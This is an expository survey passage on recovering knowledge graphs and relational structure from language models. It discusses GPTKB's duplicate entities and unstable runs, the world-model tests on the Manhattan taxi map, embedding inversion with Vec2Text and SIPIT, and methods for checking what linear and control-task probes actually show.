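The model outputs names, not identifiers, which makes it hard to tell which names refer to the same entity. The 2024 graph contains "The Elbe River", "River Elbe", "Elbe River", "river Elbe" and "Elbe" as five separate nodes. The river's length is listed as 1,094 km in three of them and 1,091 km in the other two. The opposite error is combining two things that share a name, such as Munich the city and *Munich* the film.

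GPTKB 2.0 gives each entity an identifier and a short description. When a name comes up in a new triple, the model sees the triple and the most similar entities found so far, then decides whether the name belongs to one of them. Hu and colleagues checked four samples of 100 cases by hand:

- When the pipeline merged two mentions with the same name, it was right in 98% of cases.
- When it merged mentions with different names, such as "The Big Apple" and "New York City", it was right in 91%.
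- When it kept two entities with the same name apart, it was always right.
- For 95% of entities, there was no duplicate among the 20 entities with the most similar names.

*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), the companion methods paper, attributes duplicates to language models having no native representation of entities. The duplicates are weak evidence for that, because they show only that a name in the output doesn't identify an entity. The hidden states that produced "River Elbe" and "Elbe" could still have much in common.

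Relation names vary as well. The 2024 run produced 788,000 of them, including "instanceOf", "isA" and "InstanceOf", before an algorithm merged those with similar wording. The GPTKB 2.0 knowledge base still has one relation name for every 185 triples, and the paper *GPTKB 2.0* doesn't report how accurately relations were merged. If two names for the same relation stay separate, a search for one misses the triples stored under the other.

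Many facts also appear in only one direction. Of 318,000 "spouse" triples in the 2024 graph, only 8,000 have a matching triple from the other partner. Hu and colleagues link this to the reversal curse, language models' difficulty recalling a fact in the opposite direction from the one they learned. Some triples may be missing simply because the model listed other facts about the partner instead.

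### Would a second run give the same graph?

Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. In 52 runs it gave about 21 triples each time, and in another 32 it gave about 38. Even within the group of shorter answers, the average overlap between two runs was only 0.67.

Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, repeated the whole procedure on topics small enough to finish: ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the German stock index DAX 40. They ran GPT-4.1-mini ten times per topic with its randomness setting at zero. The graphs were similar in size but did not contain the same entities. For Babylon, the average Jaccard similarity (shared entities divided by all distinct entities across the two runs) was 0.33. For two runs of equal size, this means about half the entities in each also appear in the other. The similarity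 was 0.41 for the sitcom and 0.51 for the stock index.

Some of the differences are only wording, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk". When Giordano and Razniewski also counted names with nearly identical embeddings, between 58% and 69% of entities had a match. Well-known entities were more stable than obscure ones. For Babylon, the similarity was 0.51 for the quarter of entities with the most Wikidata statements and 0.22 for those missing from Wikidata.

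The size of a graph built from a model's answers doesn't measure how much knowledge the model contains. For some models, the extraction never finished. GPT-4.1-mini's graph for Babylon ended with about 1,700 entities, whereas Llama 4 Scout's had 440,000 after 96 hours and was still growing. Many of those 440,000 were invented or had nothing to do with Babylon. Another model, Teuken, kept adding syllables to a king's name, and each longer version counted as a new entity.

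Even when a run finishes, the graph partly reflects the prompt and the model's output tendencies. In the 2024 graph, 860,000 entities have 10 triples and 66,000 have 50. These round numbers probably come from the prompt, which suggested how many triples to give based on how famous the entity was. *GPTKB Studio* (2026) applied the same procedure to seven models on a small scale, and the average number of triples per entity ranged from 10.4 for Llama-3.3-70B to 78.1 for MiniMax-M3.

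The measured accuracy covers only the triples that a model gives. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a related project that generated about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from three families of models, concludes that models omit facts more often than they get them wrong. A model may still encode a triple that is missing from GPTKB.

### Copying a graph from the prompt

Nobody has a complete list of the facts in GPT-4o-mini to compare GPTKB against. The comparison is much easier if the researchers put the graph in the prompt.

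Shen (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Distortion in LLM Graph Reconstruction*, gave three small open models 75% of the edges of 45 artificial graphs and asked for the complete lists. Of the 2,364 edges in the prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B left out 1.7%, Llama 3.1 8B 2.3% and Mistral 7B 4.6%, although they only had to copy them. The models recovered very few of the 805 withheld edges. Mistral found the most, 46, but invented 686 that were not in the graphs. In one case, Llama returned the right number of edges, but 19 were false and 19 real ones were missing, so counting edges would not have revealed the errors. The edges had no directions or relation types, and larger models may copy more reliably.

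In *Can an LLM Induce a Graph?*, Yousuf, Khatri and colleagues (2025) scattered related entities among irrelevant descriptions in long texts. They found that many models also tended to miss real connections more often than they invented false ones. Asking the models to reason step by step helped little or made the results worse.

### The Manhattan taxi map

To test what a model has learned in training, rather than what it can copy, researchers need a model whose training data came from a graph they know completely. Vafa, Chen and colleagues used the street map of Manhattan in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). The map works much like a knowledge graph, with intersections as entities, streets as directed edges and compass directions as relation types.

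Researchers trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on millions of taxi routes. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and a series of turns, such as "north" or "southeast". One model was trained on shortest routes and another on random walks through the streets. Neither was given the map. After training, each model's top prediction for the next turn was legal almost 100% of the time.

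A model can pass that test without tracking its location. Many intersections in a one-way grid allow the same turns, for instance north and east. If a model confuses two of them, its next turn is still legal, and the mistake may only show several blocks later. Vafa and colleagues give a more extreme example, a version of Connect Four on a very tall board. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, every column is legal for at least the first 1,000 moves, so a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board would make no illegal moves in that time.

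Their two tests instead compare pairs of routes, using the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory. Under this theorem, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both.

- **Sequence compression** takes two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination ahead. Any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other, so the model should accept the same continuations for both.
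- **Sequence distinction** takes two routes that end in different states. Some continuations are legal after only one of them, and the model should accept these after that route and reject them after the other. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes.

The continuations can be several turns long, so these tests can detect errors that a check of the next turn misses.

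| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | about 100% | about 100% |
| Compression | 10% | 50% |
| Distinction, precision | 35% | 99% |
| Distinction, recall | 20% | about 100% |

The random-walk model was nearly perfect at telling different states apart. But in half of the compression tests, it treated one place as two because the routes there differed. Similarly, GPTKB has five nodes for the Elbe.

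Vafa and colleagues then rebuilt the street map from routes that the random-walk model generated. Their algorithm started with the real intersections and added a street only when a route required one that didn't exist. The resulting map contained many impossible streets, including some that ran in the wrong direction for their label or passed over other streets. A map rebuilt from correct routes with random errors inserted looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional wrong turns can't explain the whole problem.

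The faults also had practical effects. Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one, as if a street were closed. Doing this at only 1% of turns cut the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model from about 99% to roughly two-thirds. At 10%, it completed very few valid routes. The random-walk model produced valid routes far more often under the same changes.

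Shortest routes never contain detours, so the test put the shortest-route model in situations unlike its training data. This explains the failure well, but it also supports the main point, because with an accurate map the model could have found a new route from wherever the detour left it.

A probe could identify the current intersection from the shortest-route model's hidden states about nine times out of ten. The model therefore had information about its position, but it didn't use that information consistently enough to produce a coherent map.

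Later work has looked at the causes. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues took models trained on the board game Othello and adapted them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but allowed the same next moves as the real ones. The models seemed to group positions by their legal next moves, which is all that next-step training directly rewards. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained a transformer to also predict its own next hidden state. They report more consistent internal maps on the taxi data than with ordinary training, which suggests that the training objective is at least partly responsible for the inconsistency.

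### Facts that a model can recognise but does not give

A model's answers can also understate its knowledge. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared the facts that three open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, expressed with those that could be read from their hidden states. It used roughly 1,700 questions about four relations, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product.

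For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, sorted them into correct and incorrect ones, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then defined knowledge by how well a score S separates the two groups:

K = (number of pairs with S(correct) > S(incorrect)) / (number of pairs).

Suppose the question is whom Carl employs, and the candidates are Ana and four wrong names. If S ranks Ana above three of the wrong names, K is 0.75.

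Gekhman and colleagues measured external knowledge using scores from the model's outputs, such as the probability it gives to each answer. They measured internal knowledge using a linear classifier they trained on hidden states to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which internal K exceeds external K. On average, internal K was 40% higher in relative terms (for example, 0.70 compared with 0.50). The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For some questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

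Part of this gap may come from the classifier's training on labelled answers, since the output scores were used without such training. OptiPrompt showed how much a trained component can pick up from examples. The classifier also only has to recognise a correct answer it is given, so to rebuild a graph this way, researchers would have to score every possible tail for every head and relation.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) finds a similar gap between storing a fact and recalling it. It profiles 13 language models on facts from Wikipedia, varying the phrasing and direction of the questions, and concludes that recall is the main bottleneck for frontier models. Letting a model reason before it answers can help it recall a fact, so researchers may get a more complete graph from the same model that way.

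## If the input text can be recovered from a vector, is its structure retained?

A text embedding model turns a whole passage into one vector, and search systems compare these vectors to find passages with similar meanings. If someone can turn the vector for "Carl employs Ana" back into that sentence, the vector must contain the complete triple, including the relation's type and direction. Recovering the whole input is therefore the most demanding reconstruction test, but the relation can still be very hard to find in a vector that passes this test.

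### Guess, embed, correct

Early attempts, which *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) reviews, recovered a text's words without their order, known as a bag of words. That is not enough to rebuild a graph, because "Carl employs Ana" and "Ana employs Carl" have the same bag of words.

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced Vec2Text, which recovers the words in order. It looks for the text x whose embedding φ(x) points in the same direction as the stored vector e:

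x̂ = argmaxₓ cos(φ(x), e).

Nobody can try every possible text, so Vec2Text improves a guess step by step:

1. A neural network trained on pairs of texts and vectors makes a first guess from e.
2. The embedding model embeds the guess.
3. A second network receives the guess, its vector, the stored vector and the difference between the two vectors, and writes a corrected text.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, up to 50 times.

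In one example, the hidden text gives an artist's birth as 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had 11 August 1974 in Erlangen, and the fourth matched the text exactly.

The table shows how often Vec2Text recovered a text exactly. The wide search keeps several candidate texts in each round instead of one.

| Embedding model | Length in tokens | First guess | 50 rounds | 50 rounds, wide search |
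|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| OpenAI ada-002 | about 32 | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| OpenAI ada-002 | about 81 | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

The 92% figure applies to texts of roughly two dozen words. Longer texts still came back with most of their words, but Morris and colleagues did not test beyond 128 tokens. The size of the vector probably doesn't explain the decline, because 81 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 take about 1,350 bits to write down, less than one bit for each of the 1,536 numbers in an ada-002 vector.

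A decoder trained on a fixed graph can store that graph in its parameters, but Vec2Text recovered texts it had not seen in training. It also needs the stored vector throughout. When it started from random tokens instead of its first guess, it still recovered about half of the texts exactly after 20 rounds. A version that never embedded its guesses recovered only 4.2% exactly after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0% for the version that did.

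Search seems to need much less of the information in a vector than recovering the text does. When Morris and colleagues added a little random noise to the vectors, search quality fell by about 2%, while the score for overlap between the recovered and original texts fell by 87%. A decoder trained on noisy vectors might have recovered more of the text.

Later work extended the attack to other embedding models. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a correction network that works with new models without retraining. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) retrained Vec2Text for newer commercial models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capitalization, it recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. For GTR-base, the model behind the 92% figure, it recovered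 only 11.1% and 14.8%. They used at most five rounds, no wide search and different texts, so the recovery rate depends heavily on the attack settings and the texts as well as the vectors.

### Different prompts, different hidden states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove a general result about language models. Two different prompts almost surely produce different final hidden states at the last token. In mathematical terms, the map from prompts to these states is injective. The proof assumes that

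- the model is a transformer that reads from left to right, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length,
- its components are real-analytic functions, which are smooth in a strong sense,
- its initial weights come at random from a continuous distribution, and
- training takes a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

A toy model shows the idea. Suppose it assigns the numbers c, e and a to "Carl", "employs" and "Ana", multiplies them by the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ for the three positions, and adds the results. The states for "Carl employs Ana" and "Ana employs Carl" then differ by

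(w₁c + w₂e + w₃a) − (w₁a + w₂e + w₃c) = (w₁ − w₃)(c − a).

This is zero only if w₁ = w₃ or c = a, and values drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of being exactly equal.

The formula for a transformer is far more complicated, but it is real-analytic, and a real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out "everywhere" by constructing, for each pair of prompts, one set of weights that gives them different last states. For example, an attention head can copy the first token where the prompts differ into the last state. Training doesn't undo this, because a gradient step can stretch or bend the space of weights but cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set with none.

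The theorem also applies to an untrained model with random weights, so hidden states can contain every triple in a prompt even if the model has learned nothing.

Nikolaou and colleagues also give a recovery algorithm, SIPIT, which needs every token's hidden state at one layer. The first token's state depends only on that token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until it finds that "Carl" reproduces that state. It then keeps "Carl" fixed and finds each later token in turn the same way. For a prompt of 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, this takes at most a million guesses, whereas the number of possible prompts is about 10⁹⁴. SIPIT uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. The theorem implies that the last token's state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou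 and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026), a slower gradient method recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with a longer search and more candidates. Most errors were in common function words, while names and other content words were almost always right. Errors in function words can matter for a graph, since "is" and "by" show who the employer is in "Ana is employed by Carl".

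### Rounding and feasibility

The theorem treats hidden states as exact real numbers, but computers round them. If w₁ and w₃ in the toy model differ by a billionth, the two sentences have different states in theory, but rounding may make them identical.

In tests, collisions were rare or absent. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found none, counting two vectors as a collision only if they were less than 0.000001 apart. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart. Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits produced no collisions either. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) rounded the hidden states, which can merge nearby vectors directly, and found no collisions at 8 bits and a small number at 4 bits.

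Many long prompts must share the same last state, because there are more possible prompts than states. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last state consists of 4,096 numbers, which at 32 bits each come to 131,072 bits. That is enough for a separate state for every possible sequence of about 7,700 tokens, but the model accepts about 128,000. Nearly all of these longer prompts are gibberish, however, and this doesn't prove that any two sensible texts share a state.

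*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) also objects that practically every language model is invertible in this sense, because hidden states have so many dimensions that different texts in any finite collection will almost certainly produce different ones. The paper proposes calling a model invertible only if someone can feasibly find and compute the inverse.

### Why presence is cheap

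The data-processing inequality states that computation cannot add information. If a vector R is computed from a sentence S and nothing else, then for any property T, such as who employs whom,

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R),

where I is mutual information. If the sentence can also be worked out from the vector, the same rule applies in the other direction and gives I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S). The two amounts must then be equal.

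*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* applies this argument to BERT. Its "very mild assumption" is that BERT never produces the same vector for different sentences or different positions. It concludes that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about BERT. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved a similar property for models that process text from left to right. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the injectivity theorem to a model's next-word probabilities, so in principle even these contain every triple in the prompt.

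In tests on Basque parts of speech, probes extracted slightly less information from BERT's vectors than from fastText vectors, which ignore the surrounding sentence. By the data-processing inequality, BERT's vectors cannot contain less of this information, so the shortfall must come from imperfect probes and limited training data. The paper recommends using the most accurate probe available to estimate mutual information, but it also calls for a rigorous measure of how easily a probe can extract a property.

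Xu and colleagues define usable information as only the information that a chosen family V of decoders can extract. Processing the data can increase usable information, but it cannot increase mutual information.

### An encrypted graph

Suppose someone encrypts a long list of triples with RSA, a cipher that lets anyone encrypt a message with a public key but requires a secret key to decrypt it. Let Y be the list's answer to whether Carl employs Ana or Ana employs Carl. If both answers are equally likely, the plain list provides one bit of information about Y. The encrypted list X also provides one bit, because only one plain list could have produced it.

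Now let V contain only decoders that can read ordinary text but cannot break the cipher. If t is the decryption procedure, then

I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0, but I_V(t(X) → Y) = 1 bit.

Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) disagrees, arguing that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The inequality is a theorem about mutual information, which decryption does not change.

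An encrypted copy of the small graph would be less secure because its 18 possible triples can form only 2¹⁸ = 262,144 different graphs. Unless the cipher adds random padding, anyone with the public key could encrypt them all and look for a match. Vec2Text and SIPIT also run the encoder on their guesses, but they can learn from a guess that is only partly right. SIPIT can confirm "Carl" before it guesses "employs", and Vec2Text can measure whether a correction brought it closer to the target. A good cipher doesn't reveal whether a guess is partly right, which makes guessing hopeless for a large graph. Text embeddings and hidden states are much easier to decode than such a cipher, though a decoder may still need many attempts.

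### Captions that lose their relations

Recovery can also fail on the structure a graph needs. Kamath, Hessel and Chang studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to captions by comparing one vector for each, in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models* (2023). They trained a decoder on about three million web captions to rebuild a caption from its vector. They then tested it on 18,100 new captions that pair nouns at random, as in "a crab lifting a rhino", so that the decoder could not rely on what usually happens.

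The table shows the percentage of captions rebuilt exactly. NegCLIP is the small CLIP model trained further with deliberately confusing wrong captions, and SBERT is a sentence embedding model trained only on text.

| Type of caption | CLIP, small | NegCLIP | CLIP, large | SBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an orange cat | 38.2 | 42.2 | 81.8 | 91.8 |
| a cat and a dog | 13.4 | 52.8 | 48.4 | 56.0 |
| a cat chasing a dog | 6.6 | 39.4 | 37.2 | 48.8 |
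| a cat to the left of a dog | 6.2 | 36.2 | 17.8 | 44.8 |
| an orange cat and a brown dog | 17.8 | 35.6 | 23.6 | 32.8 |
| a cat before chasing a dog | 3.4 | 19.2 | 21.6 | 4.8 |
| a cat yawning and a dog stretching | 1.8 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 10.8 |
| two cats and four dogs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Captions with several objects and attributes were hardest to reconstruct, and the decoder often attached an attribute to the wrong noun. It decoded SBERT's vector for "a dentist after examining an ape" as "an ape after examining a dentist". The output kept both entities and the type of relation but lost the relation's direction, as in the small graph.

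A single vector can hold the information in these captions. When Kamath and colleagues trained an encoder specifically for reconstruction, the same kind of decoder rebuilt an average of 92.9% of the captions, excluding those with numbers or negations. NegCLIP's advantage over the small CLIP, whose vectors are the same size, also suggests that the training objective matters.

CLIP's vectors may still contain the information that the decoder failed to recover. The decoder gets only one attempt, and Vec2Text, which eventually recovered 92% of a set of texts, got none of them exactly right on its first guess. The decoder may also be biased toward familiar events, such as a dog chasing a cat. It also often added details, turning "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand", which partly explains why the large CLIP scored only 33.0% on captions as simple as "a cat".

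In a second test, Kamath and colleagues used pairs of images whose captions differ by one word. When the decoder failed to rebuild one or both captions, the large CLIP model also failed to match the captions to the right images in 96% of cases. When the decoder rebuilt both, CLIP still failed in 59%. CLIP could therefore rarely use information that this decoder could not recover, and often failed even when the decoder recovered it. Some of those failures may come from the part of CLIP that processes the images.

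### Who employs whom?

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested direction without a trained decoder. They began with 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" and compared each with two variants:

- "The author was saved by the lawyer" has the same meaning but different grammar.
- "The author saved the lawyer" has the same grammar but swaps the roles.

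Denning and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between hidden states that summarise sentences, such as the state at the full stop, in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. Similarity depended on grammar and not on who did what to whom, whereas people's similarity ratings did reflect these roles. The researchers also found little evidence of role information in any subset of hidden units, although some attention heads captured it reliably. Given the query "Carl employs Ana", a search system that compared these hidden states would tend to rank "Ana employs Carl" above "Ana is employed by Carl", even though the latter means the same as the query.

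Two vectors can be very similar, however, and still differ in a way that a simple decoder can read. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, model a sentence's vector as a sum of words bound to roles:

h = Carl ⊗ subject + employs ⊗ verb + Ana ⊗ object.

Here ⊗ multiplies every coordinate of the word's vector by every coordinate of the role's vector. Suppose all these vectors have length 1, the words are at right angles to each other, and the subject and object roles have a cosine similarity of ρ. Swapping Carl and Ana then gives a vector whose cosine similarity to the original is

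(1 + 2ρ) / 3.

If ρ is 0.9, the vectors for the two sentences have a similarity of 0.93. A linear decoder can still identify the subject without error, as long as no role vector is a combination of the others. The sentence vectors become identical only when ρ reaches 1. If every word has the same role, the sum is a bag of words, which *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) uses as a comparison case because it contains no structure.

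Sums of this form, after a linear transformation, explained more than 90% of the variation in sentence vectors from three embedding models: ModernBERT, EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Zhang and McCoy also trained linear probes to identify the subject, verb and object of sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 possible occupations. The probes were highly accurate for all three roles on every model. A probe that could detect which two occupations a sentence mentioned, but not their roles, would identify the right subject only half the time. These vectors therefore distinguish "the actor will see the chef" from "the chef will see the actor".

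All of these sentences are active, though, so the subject always comes first and is always the one who acts. The probes could be relying on word order alone. One could check this by training them on active sentences to identify who acts, then testing them on passive ones, where that person comes last.

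## What does a successful probe show?

Word order is only one of the shortcuts that can give a probe high accuracy. To find out whether a probe relies on a shortcut, researchers have to change the labels, the model, the test examples or the hidden state and see whether the result changes.

### Training and scoring a probe

To probe for who employs whom, researchers would run a language model on many sentences about employers and employees and label each hidden state by, for example, whether the first person named is the employer. They would train the probe on most of the labelled states and measure its accuracy on the rest.

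Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that probing accuracy depends on the probe, the model, the model's training data and the probing data, so a score of 87.8% means little by itself. Researchers usually compare the score with a lower bound, such as the accuracy of always predicting the most common label. Some also estimate an upper bound by training a full network for the task.

### Random labels

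Many early studies probed for parts of speech. Most words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe can do well by recognising the word and recalling its label from training. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that could link the vector for "walk" to the label "verb" without any information about the word's role in the sentence.

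*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can memorise. Its control task gives every word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeps that tag wherever the word appears, so "cat" might always be an adverb. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

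They probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones, so nearly all its extra capacity goes into memorising. Cutting the probe to ten units barely lowers its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the usual way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably help.

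Hewitt and Liang also probed for the links in a sentence's grammatical tree, which are closer to a graph's edges. For each word, the probe had to find the word it depends on. The control task attached each word to itself, the first word or the last word, again using one randomly chosen rule per vocabulary word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real links and 93.0% on the control. A bilinear probe, which multiplies the two words' vectors through a matrix, scored 89.0% on the real links and 82.4% on the control. The hidden-layer probe's higher score on the real links may come from information that the bilinear probe cannot read, or from memorising, and selectivity alone does not show which.

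*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that the ideal solution to a control task is pure memorisation, unlike the real task. "Love", for example, can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy comes from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A probe can only look up the tag for "walk" if the vector reveals that the word is "walk", so control accuracy also depends on how easily the probe can read the word's identity from the vector.

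A control task also tests for only the shortcut it was designed to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. To control for this, the study shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average margin was 0.284 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a graph, one could similarly shuffle the relation labels among sentences that mention the same two people.

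### Random weights

Another comparison keeps the real labels and randomises the model. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's context-free word vectors through an untrained network, and a linear probe still labelled 96.3% of words with the correct part of speech, compared with 97.2% on ELMo's trained first layer and 96.6% on its second. Random layers mix the words of a sentence together but need not destroy information about them, and the injectivity theorem likewise applies to untrained models.

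A probe on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than one on an untrained network, but its selectivity is higher (31.4 compared with 20.6). Hewitt and Liang take this as evidence that probes on the trained layer depend less on word identity and more on something the model has learned.

For typed, directed relations, the most relevant figures come from Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. One of their tasks marks two expressions in a sentence, such as "shaman" and "herbs" in "The shaman cured him with herbs". The probe has to choose among 19 labels, and the correct one here, Instrument-Agency(e2, e1), gives both the type and the direction. It sees only the vectors of the marked expressions:

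| Vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Context-free word vectors | 55.8% |
| First layer above them, random weights | 69.1% |
| First layer above them, trained | 75.2% |

A probe given only the two expressions, without the surrounding sentence, is right more than half the time. Context adds 19.4 points, but random layers provide 13.3 of them. Reporting the 75.2% accuracy without these comparisons would make the trained layer look far more informative about relations than it is.

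### Counting bits

Voita and Titov propose to measure how much effort a probe's accuracy takes. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label yᵢ a probability p(yᵢ | hᵢ), she needs

−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ) bits.

Bob doesn't have the probe at first, so the total must also include the bits he needs to get it. In the "online" version, Alice sends a small first batch of labels uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on that batch, Alice uses it to compress the next one, and they retrain as more labels arrive. The total message is short if the probe becomes accurate after few examples.

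Labelling whether Carl or Ana is the employer in each of 16 sentences takes 16 bits without compression. If a probe needs two examples before it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct label in every later sentence, the total is 2 + 14 × 0.15 ≈ 4.1 bits. If a second probe needs twelve examples to get there, its total is 12.6 bits, even though both end up equally accurate.

A "variational" version instead counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. It gives these results for parts of speech in ELMo:

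| Vectors | Labels | Accuracy | Code length (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | Real tags | 93.7% | 163 |
| Context-free | Random tags | 96.3% | 267 |
| First layer | Real tags | 97.5% | 85 |
| First layer | Random tags | 91.9% | 470 |

On the context-free vectors, the probe is more accurate for random tags than for real ones, but the code for the random tags is much longer. Accuracy gave this misleading ranking in eight of ten probe designs, but code length never did. The method also removes unnecessary hidden units from the probe. Starting with 1,000 units in each of two layers, it kept 33 and 49 for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

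On the relation task, the code takes 11.5 kilobits with context-free vectors, 9.7 with random layers and 8.0 with trained ones, so trained layers shorten it about twice as much as random ones. Like usable information, code length measures how readable a property is. But code length, like accuracy, can't show which of two correlated properties the probe is using. If the nouns alone suggest the relation, a probe can learn that pattern quickly and produce a short code.

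### Typical categories

Before most of the work on probes, research on "is a kind of" showed that a classifier can rely on a correlated property instead of the relation it is meant to detect. Researchers trained classifiers on the vectors of two words, such as "cat" and "animal", to predict whether the first is a kind of the second. In *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) tested such classifiers on five datasets, some of which also covered other kinds of inference, such as from "flu" to "fever".

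A classifier that has seen many true pairs ending in "animal" can accept any pair with that ending, so Levy and colleagues made sure no word appeared in both the training and test sets. They then hid the first word of each pair. On four of the five datasets, this lowered the best F1 score by less than 0.05, and on one it made no difference. The classifiers were mostly detecting whether the second word was a typical category.

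Levy and colleagues confirmed this by recombining the words of true pairs into false ones, such as (banana, animal). Across all the classifiers, the acceptance rate for false pairs was about 0.935 times the rate for true pairs. A classifier that accepted 80% of the true pairs would also accept about 75% of the false ones.

For linear classifiers, the cause is simple algebra. A linear classifier that receives two vectors side by side computes a score of the form a(x) + b(y), with no term that depends on x and y together. In the small graph, it would have to accept (Ana, Ben) and (Ben, Carl) as parent and child and reject (Ana, Carl) and (Ben, Ben). The two true pairs have a combined score of

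a(Ana) + b(Ben) + a(Ben) + b(Carl),

and so do the two false pairs. If both true pairs are above the threshold, at least one false pair must be too, however many dimensions the vectors have. A probe for links has to combine the two vectors in some other way. It can multiply them, as the bilinear probe does, or, like the Polar Probe, use the distance and direction between them.

When Levy and colleagues added a term for the similarity of the two words, the ratio fell from 0.935 to 0.618, but F1 scores improved only slightly. They suspect that the vectors may not contain the relation at all. Each word's vector records which words tend to appear near it. From "animals such as cats", the vectors record that "such" appears near "animals" and near "cats", but not that the two appeared in the same phrase. A language model's hidden states come from a whole sentence, so they can contain the relation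 itself, but a probe may still use the shortcut.

### Predicting the vector from its features

If a suspected shortcut is known, researchers can give it to the probe and measure what the hidden state adds, which is the idea behind *Conditional probing*. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, control for several properties at once by turning the probe around. Their encoding probe predicts the hidden state h from a list of features y, such as the speaker's identity and the current speech sound:

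ĥ = Wy + b.

They measure the share of the variation in h that the features fail to explain,

UV = (sum of squared errors) / (total sum of squares) = 1 − R²,

then remove one group of features, retrain the probe and record how much UV rises. The rise is that group's contribution beyond what the others already explain.

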